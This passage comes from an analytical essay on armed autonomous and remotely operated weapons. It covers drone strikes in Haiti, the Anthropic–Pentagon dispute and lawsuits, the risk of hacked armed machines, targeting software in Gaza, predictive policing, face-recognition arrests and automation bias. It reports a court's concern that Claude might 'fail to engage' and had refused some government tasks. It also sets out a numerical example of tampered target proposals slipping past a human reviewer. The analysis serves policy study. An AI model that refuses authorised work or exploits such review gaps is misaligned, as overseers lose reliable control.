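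Ten years later, there are still few known American cases, and San Francisco withdrew its permission for lethal robots after the public objected. Both facts count somewhat against his prediction, although objections from groups like his may partly explain them.

Haiti has gone much further. Its security forces have used explosive drones, piloted by people, against armed gangs since 2025. The UN office that investigates abuses in Haiti counted at least 1,167 people killed and 459 injured there between July and September 2026. Africa Global Village's *Haiti* reports that more than half of these casualties came during ground or air operations against gangs, sometimes with help from a private military company that uses drones. More than 16% of the people killed or injured in those operations had no association with gangs, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en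 trois mois, selon l'ONU* (2026). That is about 130 people or more in three months.

This figure covers gunfire on the ground as well as drones. The UN office found that explosive drones alone killed at least four people, two of them children, and injured ten others in one quarter, so the total since 2025 must be at least as high. Neither news account reports who flew the drones or how many of the adults belonged to gangs.

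The deaths in Haiti support Stanley's worry more than Heyns's or Asaro's. People chose the targets, so the deaths aren't evidence of what software would have done. They do show that keeping a pilot in control doesn't ensure that police use explosives only as a last resort. Haiti's police would be dangerous with any weapon, given that the same UN office recorded 44 executions or attempted executions involving them that quarter, up from 14 in the previous one.

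These numbers can't be applied directly to an American or European city, because Haitian gangs hold whole neighbourhoods and killed at least 105 people in two attacks on the town of Kenscoff in July and August. More people might have died if officers had been sent on foot, and nobody has published a comparison. But an explosion in a crowded neighbourhood is hard to confine to one person, however carefully the pilot aims.

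### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Most critics of autonomous weapons can only lobby governments, but the Pentagon already used products from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) points out that such weapons fit a description, in draft text from UN talks, of weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.

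In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that without proper oversight, the weapons could not match the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together to make the systems more reliable.

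Amodei's position is far from Heyns's. Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He objects to unreliable weapons, so a good enough test record and proper supervision could remove his objection, though never Heyns's.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave his side of the clash with Anthropic in a podcast, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, in which a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye. He also asked who could oppose a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for each example he raised, but he couldn't predict every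 use over the next 20 years and did not want to negotiate exceptions one at a time. Anthropic disputes parts of his version and says the limits it sought were narrow.

Michael's examples involve shooting at missiles and drones, the easiest cases for autonomy, and if his account is right, Anthropic was prepared to allow them. The two sides couldn't settle who would decide about future cases. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). This is a reasonable concern, since elected governments rather than software suppliers answer for wars, and an army can't stop to renegotiate a contract during one.

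Parnell also said that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). If so, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's limit. "Lawful" is also a loose standard here, since Liang says that the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has not been clearly defined. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal deprived the military of one supplier but did not rule out autonomous weapons.

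On 27 February Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that allows it to exclude a company from defence contracts. The formal notice followed on 4 March, and the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth made designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court.

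Anthropic won one case and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its software. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into Claude, and Claude had already failed to do some tasks that government users requested.

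Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Her distinction matters for security because a supply-chain attack is secret and unauthorised, whereas Anthropic had told its customer what Claude would not do. But the majority was right that whoever trains a model can change how a weapon built on it behaves, and an army that depends on the model may not be able to check for such changes. Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are reliable or lawful.

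On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. But Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*).

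## The argument that a hackable machine should not be armed

Heyns and Arkin disagree about autonomous weapons, but both have in mind a machine that still obeys the people who sent it. Other critics worry about what happens if an outsider hacks it. Their argument also applies to remotely operated machines, since someone who hacks an armed police robot may be able to fire its weapon even if the robot can't fire on its own.

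Put as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Any machine that runs on software or connects to a network has flaws that an outsider could exploit.
2. If the machine is armed, an outsider who exploits a flaw may be able to injure or kill people with it.
3. Machines that run the same software, or depend on the same server, can fail together.
4. Armed people carry much less of this risk, because nobody can take over hundreds of them in the same way at the same moment.
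5. Arming the machines therefore creates a danger that arming people does not.

Even if all of this is true, an army might still be right to arm its machines. A critic who concludes that nobody should arm them must also argue that the danger outweighs the lives the machines would save.

### Scharre, UNIDIR and Joh

Scharre (2016) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Markoff (2016), in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, described him as a former Pentagon official who helped establish American policy on such weapons. Scharre left law and ethics aside. He assumed that the weapon works properly most of the time, and asked about its "damage potential", meaning how much harm it could do between going wrong and being stopped by a person.

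He compared two weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the software in both misidentified friendly radars as enemy ones, the HARM could hit only something close to where the crew had aimed it, while the Harpy would have hours to find a wrong target. Each can strike only once, but a reusable autonomous drone with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

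Scharre then considered the total damage that all identical weapons in use at one time could do. Hackers who can get into one can probably get into the rest, and he feared "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. People make mistakes too, but he thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one.

Scharre's main military example is a pair of accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. Operators were involved both times and failed to prevent the deaths, but they then regained control and stopped the batteries from firing on more friendly aircraft. Scharre argued that a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing on them, which is plausible but untested, since nobody used such a system.

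Scharre was comparing autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, not with soldiers. His argument supports keeping a person to authorise each attack. It gives less support to the claim that a hackable machine should carry no weapon, because the semi-autonomous drones he preferred can also be hacked.

In 2017 the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons asked governments whether anyone could make such machines foolproof against hacking. Vignard reported that the answer from industry experts appeared to be a clear no (*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published that year by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute). She wrote that all systems have exploitable vulnerabilities and that a flaw in shared code is repeated in every weapon that uses the code.

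Ordinary weapons have the same problem, but Vignard argued that a flaw in an autonomous weapon might go unnoticed for longer because its operators are further away and less involved in running it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. Operators who are used to seeing a machine solve problems in surprising ways may also watch a hijacked one for some time before they suspect an attack.

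She imagined an intruder turning a weapon on civilians, on essential infrastructure or on the army that owned it. After a single such incident, the army might have to stop using every weapon of the same type while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack.

In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Joh argued that armed police robots with some autonomy would probably be vulnerable to criminal hacking, since researchers had already hacked smart cars, insulin monitors, refrigerators and locks. The analogy is weaker if robot makers take more care over security than the makers of those products, as they might. She thought it made sense to ban police robots that decide to use force without a human until there were policies on control, security and accountability. But she wanted lawmakers to weigh the hacks and malfunctions she considered inevitable against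 the gains in safety.

These writers did not all reach the argument independently. Vignard quotes Scharre on hacking. The American digital rights group EFF, which lists hacking among the dangers of military AI, thanks both for comments on its paper. The number of people who repeat the argument is therefore weak evidence for it, much weaker than tests of real weapons.

### What testers found in American weapons

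The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined security tests of American weapons from 2012 to 2017. Testers routinely found serious flaws in "nearly all" the weapons under development, according to FedScoop's *Weapon systems widely vulnerable to hacking, GAO report says*. In one case, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day, according to OODA Loop's *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018).

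GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) partly attributes the testers' success to basic failings such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. The officials in charge believed the weapons were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

These were demonstrations by the government's own testers, not confirmed enemy attacks. GAO cautions that developers may fix flaws before a weapon enters service, and that most of these results predate the Pentagon's tighter rules. But it believes the Pentagon knows about only a fraction of the flaws, because testers didn't examine every weapon or try everything a capable enemy would. According to CNAS, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already warned in 2013 that nobody could defend with confidence against the most sophisticated attacks.

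An outsider must also be able to reach a weapon's flaws, and the evidence for this is weaker. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, Olejnik argues that weapons almost certainly contain serious flaws but that these are hard to reach, because armies keep many weapons off public networks and some use unusual technology that few outsiders understand. He adds that a supply-chain attack might get round these barriers. A cheap drone with commercial parts and a radio link is probably much easier to reach than a nuclear bomber. The premise that exploitable flaws exist is therefore well supported, but the chance that somebody will exploit one must vary greatly between weapons.

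### A thousand people and a thousand machines

A hack that compromises many machines at once can make a force more dangerous, even if each machine is more reliable than a person. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose one force has 1,000 human operators, each with a 0.1% chance of carrying out a wrongful attack in a given year, for an average of one wrongful attack a year. Another force has 1,000 machines, each with only a 0.01% chance of carrying out a wrongful attack without being hacked, for an average of 0.1 a year. But each year there is also a 0.5% chance that an intruder compromises software that 200 of the machines share and makes each of them carry out one attack. This adds an average of one attack a year (0.5% of 200).

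| | 1,000 people | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average from separate failures | 1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Average from shared compromise | 0 | 1 a year |
| Total average | 1 a year | 1.1 a year |
| Years with no wrongful attack | about 37% | about 90% |
| Chance of 200 attacks at once | practically none | 0.5% a year |

The averages are close, but only the machines can produce 200 wrongful attacks at once.

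A good record over a few years is poor evidence that an armed fleet is safe from hackers. Shared compromise accounts for about 90% of the harm expected from the machines, but there is a 95% chance that none would happen in ten years. In that case, the machines would average one wrongful attack over the decade and the people would average ten, so an army that watched both forces would probably decide that the machines were far safer.

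The comparison also depends heavily on the chance of a shared compromise. If that chance is 0.45% a year, the two forces average the same number of wrongful attacks. At 0.1%, the machines average 0.3 a year and look clearly better, while at 2% they average 4.1 and look much worse.

The difference between 1 and 1.1 understates the harm hacking could do, because it counts only victims. Two hundred attacks in an afternoon could overwhelm the hospitals, and a neighbouring country might take them for a deliberate assault and strike back. Scharre worried about this kind of escalation. An intruder can also choose to attack during a crisis, whereas accidents happen at random.

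Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities together, often because a commander ordered them to. The example treats human failures as entirely separate, so in this respect it is biased against machines.

### Bribed soldiers, hackable bombers and patient spies

Defenders of armed machines dispute the premise that armed people carry much less of the risk, pointing out that enemies have always bribed soldiers, deceived them and planted agents among them. This isn't a very convincing answer to the fear of 200 simultaneous attacks, because a spy would have to corrupt 200 soldiers one by one, and any of them might report him. Scharre adds that people can ignore an order that makes no sense, such as one to attack their own side.

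People are less independent when they rely on the same information. If an intruder altered a police force's list of stolen cars, hundreds of officers might start stopping innocent drivers, some of them at gunpoint. An officer who saw a frightened family in the car might realise that something was wrong, but perhaps not soon enough. A hacked decision-support system can thus misdirect many armed people at once, even if no machine is armed.

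A force of machines is also vulnerable to bribery, because it still needs people to maintain it. GAO describes the people who operate weapons as a significant source of cybersecurity vulnerability. Bribing an engineer who can send out software updates might give the enemy 200 machines, while bribing a soldier gives it one rifle.

Another reply to the same premise is that crewed aircraft and ordinary missiles can be hacked too. On this view, a soldier with only a rifle is the wrong comparison, because much of a modern army's firepower already runs on software. Olejnik cites a Pentagon briefing, declassified in 2021, according to which auditors had identified security risks in several systems, including a guided missile and the B-2 bomber. The details are still classified, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were.

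If hackability alone were enough reason to disarm a machine, an army would have to disarm its bombers too, and hardly anybody wants that. Critics can answer that a crew may notice something wrong and take over, though GAO lists the pilot's oxygen supply among the functions that depend on software. They can also answer that an army has few bombers but may have thousands of identical drones. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the danger a matter of degree.

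Another reply is that an intruder might rather spy than shoot. A foreign intelligence service that got into an enemy's drones could watch their video for months, but would lose this access soon after hijacking one. Vignard notes that a secret flaw becomes worthless once somebody announces, discovers or uses it. If intruders do prefer spying, the premise that arming a machine turns its flaws into physical force is weaker, because they could use that force but would seldom want to.

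That is probably right most of the time, and it should lower estimates of how often hijackings will happen, but it is much less reassuring about how bad they would be. A government that had kept such access secret for years would be most tempted to use it on the first day of a war, when the most machines were armed. A criminal who hated the police might have no interest in spying.

### Never arm them, or arm them with limits

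None of these three writers quite defends the strong conclusion that nobody should ever arm a machine that an outsider could hack. Joh comes closest, but her ban covers only police robots that decide by themselves whether to use force, and it would end once the right policies existed. Scharre would have a person authorise attacks wherever communications allow, and accept the risk of autonomous weapons only if the military need were very high. Vignard calls for armies to secure their weapons against attack and does not propose a ban.

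A weaker conclusion is that armies and police may arm hackable machines only within limits. They could limit how far a machine can travel, how long it can search, how much ammunition it carries, how many machines with the same software they arm at once, and who can send the machines commands or updates. Scharre notes that today's automatic defensive guns have crews on the same ship or base, who control them by wire and can disable them by hand if the software stops responding.

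In the example, suppose no single intrusion could reach more than 20 machines. If the yearly chance of an intrusion stayed at 0.5%, the average would fall from 1.1 wrongful attacks a year to 0.2. But attackers would now have many small groups of machines to try. If this raised the chance of a successful intrusion to 5%, the average would return to 1.1, though the worst case would be 20 attacks instead of 200.

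Limits would make the machines less useful. The Pentagon wants large numbers of cheap weapons, and Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that warfare will probably shift towards large networked swarms over the next several decades. Giving different groups of machines different software would contain an intrusion, but Vignard warns that it would also make it harder for the machines to work together. CNAS (2025) describes a fictional mission in which a team of drones can't resolve conflicting assessments of whether a target is hostile, and argues that such teams have risks beyond those of the individual drones.

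Commanders in the field have limited control over the shared flaw, because contractors may have built it in years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) criticises studies of military accidents for focusing on what armies do once software is in service and neglecting how companies develop it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress for a different limit, a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. This would help against an intruder who can mislead the software but can't fake the operator's approval, though one who controls the channel that carries the approval might be able to do both.

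The weak conclusion is easier to defend for armies, which already depend on hackable weapons and may lose a war without them. The strong conclusion is more plausible for police. An unarmed robot can already look round a corner or carry a telephone to a barricaded man, so a department gives up relatively little by not arming it. An unarmed robot might still not be enough in rare cases like Dallas.

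How strict the limits should be depends on facts outside the argument's premises. These include how often outsiders have taken control of armed machines, rather than jamming them or watching their video, and how many machines one intrusion can reach before somebody notices. They also include whether a person approving attacks would catch a compromised machine's bad choices, whether cutting the radio link prevents more intrusions than it leaves operators unable to stop, and how far engineers can reduce the chance of many machines being compromised together.

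Some problems in weapons may be getting harder to find. In June 2026 GAO reported that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the Pentagon testing office's oversight of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* says GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem.

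## Whether automated decisions are more accurate, and whether human approval corrects them

People disagree about how often automated systems make mistakes, even when nobody has hacked them. Arkin expected them to become at least as good as soldiers at recognising lawful targets, but campaigners against autonomous weapons doubt it. Both sides often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes before anybody gets hurt.

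If software marks 100 people as enemy fighters and 90 of them are, it is correct for 90% of the people it marks. That figure doesn't show how many fighters it missed, or whether an analyst would have been more or less accurate.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed accounts of software proposing targets on a large scale come from Israel's war in Gaza. Israel's Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

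+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed the existence of Lavender, drawing on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said the software learned the characteristics of known militants and searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

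About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was an error, because the armed groups include no women.

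If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The real number could be quite different, because a sample of several hundred has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the officers kept changing the minimum score for putting someone on the list. B. said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. Lowering it would probably have raised the error rate.

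It's also unclear what counted as a correct answer. The sample was used to check whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. Someone the law protected as a civilian could therefore have counted as a correct match.

The army rejects most of this. In its full statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says army rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

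The officers and the army could both be right about the examinations, since staff may ignore an army's rules, but their accounts conflict on whether the software rates people. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, supports the officers on this. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scored each person's likelihood of being a militant. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, but many of its sources were also unnamed, because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

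The Post's sources described reviews that varied more. Vetting a proposed target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from people to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the predictions, and another source said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

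*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation in concluding that the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. That seems too strong, because checking only that somebody is male needn't take longer than 20 seconds. But B.'s 20-second figure is one officer's account of how he handled junior targets, so it isn't an average for the army.

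The number of people to review makes hasty reviews more plausible. Reviewing 37,000 people would take 185,000 hours at five hours each, or about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. The Post reported that around 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that the machine produced 100 a day. Each target was bound to get less attention unless the army added reviewers at the same rate or accepted fewer targets.

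None of this shows whether the software was more accurate than the analysts it replaced. The army told the Post that its tools made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. But the Post also learned of an internal audit in which software for processing Arabic did worse than a human officer would have. One program couldn't tell whether "watermelon" was a code word for a bomb or meant the fruit. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) says that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

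B., who had used the software, trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's argument. But he also said that the machine's coldness "made it easier". Two of the magazine's sources said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, often in strikes on family homes. The army says it weighs each strike individually. If the sources are right, many civilians died because of a limit that commanders had set, and would have died even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

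### What a fair comparison with soldiers would need

No public data compare autonomous weapons with soldiers under similar conditions. Targeting in Gaza can't provide this comparison, because people approved the targets and no analysts reviewed the same cases without software.

A useful trial would give soldiers and machines the same scenes, with the same rules on when to fire. Some scenes would have to include people and vehicles that neither should attack, such as ambulances, farmers carrying tools and wounded soldiers. Ukraine's guidance trials tested whether a drone could find and hit a moving vehicle, which is a different skill from judging whether to fire. The testers would need to know the right answer for every scene from evidence that neither the soldiers nor the machines had. They would also have to count missed targets, because a weapon that never fired would harm no civilians.

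If wrongful attacks are rare, the trial would have to be large. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 1% of scenes and the machine in 0.5%, the testers would need to test each on about 4,700 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Simulation could supply that many scenes, but it might leave out the smoke, broken sensors and enemy tricks that cause errors in war. The soldiers would also know that nobody was shooting at them, so they would probably behave better than they do in battle. That would bias the trial against the machine, because Arkin's case for it rests on how fear and anger affect people.

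### Crime predictions in Plainfield, New Jersey

Crime prediction is easier to test because police keep records of reported crimes. The news organisation The Markup tested Geolitica, a program formerly called PredPol that used past crime reports to predict where and when certain crimes would occur. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime that somebody later reported.

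Each prediction covered a box about 500 feet across, one police shift of nearly 12 hours, and a type of crime. The reporters counted a prediction as correct if a crime of that type occurred there during the shift, and they made the boxes slightly larger to allow for imprecise addresses. They left out the 129 predictions whose boxes police had visited, since a patrol might have deterred the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives the results for the two main categories:

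| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share that matched a reported crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that the software predicted | 20 | 8 |

The headline figure makes the software look worse than it was, because people reported only 336 crimes of the predicted types during those months. If each crime could match just one prediction, even flawless software that made 23,631 predictions would have been right only about 1.4% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that Geolitica predicted, which was 34 of 336, or about 10%. That is still poor for a program that issued around 80 predictions a day in a town of 54,000 people.

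The analysis covers one town and one product, whose maker planned to shut down at the end of 2023. It also misses crimes that nobody reported, which could include some that the software predicted correctly. The reporters had no predictions from officers to compare with the software's. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used the software, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. If they were right, the software added little, but their opinion doesn't show that they were.

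A wrong prediction can do harm if officers act on it and look for a crime where there isn't one. An earlier investigation by The Markup had found that the program's predictions fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 places. In Plainfield the errors probably did little harm because officers ignored almost all the predictions, right or wrong. A captain said he didn't believe they had used the program often, "if at all", and the department dropped it after paying $20,500 for the first year.

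### A false match in Detroit

Face recognition has led police to arrest innocent people even though officers were supposed to check the results. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for a theft of watches from a shop, which he had not committed, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photo of him.

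The police sought confirmation by showing a security contractor six photographs, including one of Williams, and she picked him out. But she hadn't seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. Face-recognition software searches a large collection of photographs for the person who looks most like the one in the image, so when it is wrong, it tends to pick an innocent lookalike. Somebody who compares that lookalike with the same blurry image is likely to make the same mistake.

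Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. By then Detroit officers had also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she hadn't committed. These cases show that human review can fail, but not how often. Estimating that would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many false matches officers rejected.

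### Why people approve wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead somebody to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. Better software can make the bias worse, because somebody who has seen it get 200 cases right has little reason to check the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

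The standard military example is the pair of Patriot air-defence accidents in 2003, which killed two British airmen and an American pilot. In one, the battery's software misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted the classification. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a combination of machine and human failures, including faults in the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft and an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The crews prevented further shootings, as Scharre pointed out, but only after the first mistake in each case had killed somebody.

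People can also err by overruling a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues say that the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988 and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their software might therefore cause some accidents as well as prevent others.

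Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a partly hidden aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong, and the adviser was described to participants as either extensively tested or still in testing.

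People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% among those with the most. The researchers think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Some of the advice was right, so these percentages measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

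At West Point, the US Army's officer academy, 236 cadets took the same test in 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age, they estimated that cadets followed that advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

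The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this may not reflect widespread distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. The reported rejections may therefore include cadets who had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

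The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Trusting a well-tested system more is usually sensible, but it could also help an intruder, because a system that has been tampered with keeps its good reputation until somebody discovers the tampering.

The experiment doesn't prove that West Point's training made the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished it. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole. The cadets were also not under fire, and they judged ten aircraft rather than dozens of targets a day for weeks.

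Every participant also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. An officer who receives a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first, and may never form his own opinion. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well human approval would work in that job.

Automation bias also can't fully explain what officers said happened in Gaza. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the main dangers of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it. But the officers told +972 Magazine that the army had, in effect, instructed them to treat Lavender's output as an order. If so, training them to be more sceptical would have done little good unless their commanders had also let them act on their doubts.

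### How tampering can get past a reviewer

Suppose, for illustration, that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. An intruder then tampers with the software's inputs so that 400 of the next 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the reviewer keeps rejecting wrong and right targets at the same rates.

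| | Before tampering | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets proposed | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong targets rejected | 30 | 120 |
| Right targets rejected | 45 | 30 |
| Targets approved | 925 | 850 |
| Wrong targets approved | 70 | 280 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 7.6% | 33% |

Before the tampering, the reviewer lowers the share of wrong targets from 10% to 7.6%, but he rejects more right targets than wrong ones. After the tampering, he catches four times as many wrong targets as before but still approves 280 others. To bring the share back down to 7.6%, he would have to catch about 88% of the wrong targets.

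A supervisor watching the totals might notice the attack, because the number of rejections doubles from 75 to 150. An intruder could avoid this by making smaller changes. If only 120 of the proposals were wrong, the reviewer would reject 80 targets instead of 75, and the supervisor would probably attribute the difference to chance. The reviewer would approve 84 wrong targets, 14 more than without an attack.

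The assumption that he keeps working the same way could be wrong. Obvious errors might make him suspicious, so that he checked everything more carefully and approved fewer than 70% of the false targets. But an intruder who chose convincing false targets could get him to approve more than 70%.

### When approval is a real check

Human approval corrects errors only if the reviewer has time to examine the case. A minute may be enough to recognise a tank in open country, but far too little to establish that a man belongs to an armed group. When a missile leaves 90 seconds to respond, as in Emil Michael's example, a person may be able to do little more than agree with the machine. An army that wants a missile defence this fast should admit that the software is making the decision, and limit what the software can shoot at.

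Extra time helps little if the reviewer has only the evidence that led to the software's error. The contractor in Detroit could have studied the video all day and still picked out Williams. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have been a better test, because that information didn't come from the video. In Israel, according to the NZ Herald, senior commanders didn't know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they couldn't tell which ones needed a second source. Independent evidence also improves security, because an intruder who has altered one camera's images would have to alter the other source as well.

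A reviewer also has to be free to reject targets. B. recalled superiors shouting at his unit to bring them more targets. An officer under that pressure may approve doubtful ones even when he has the time and evidence to reject them. Commanders can make refusal easier by not judging officers on how many targets they approve, and by cancelling any strike that nobody approves in time.

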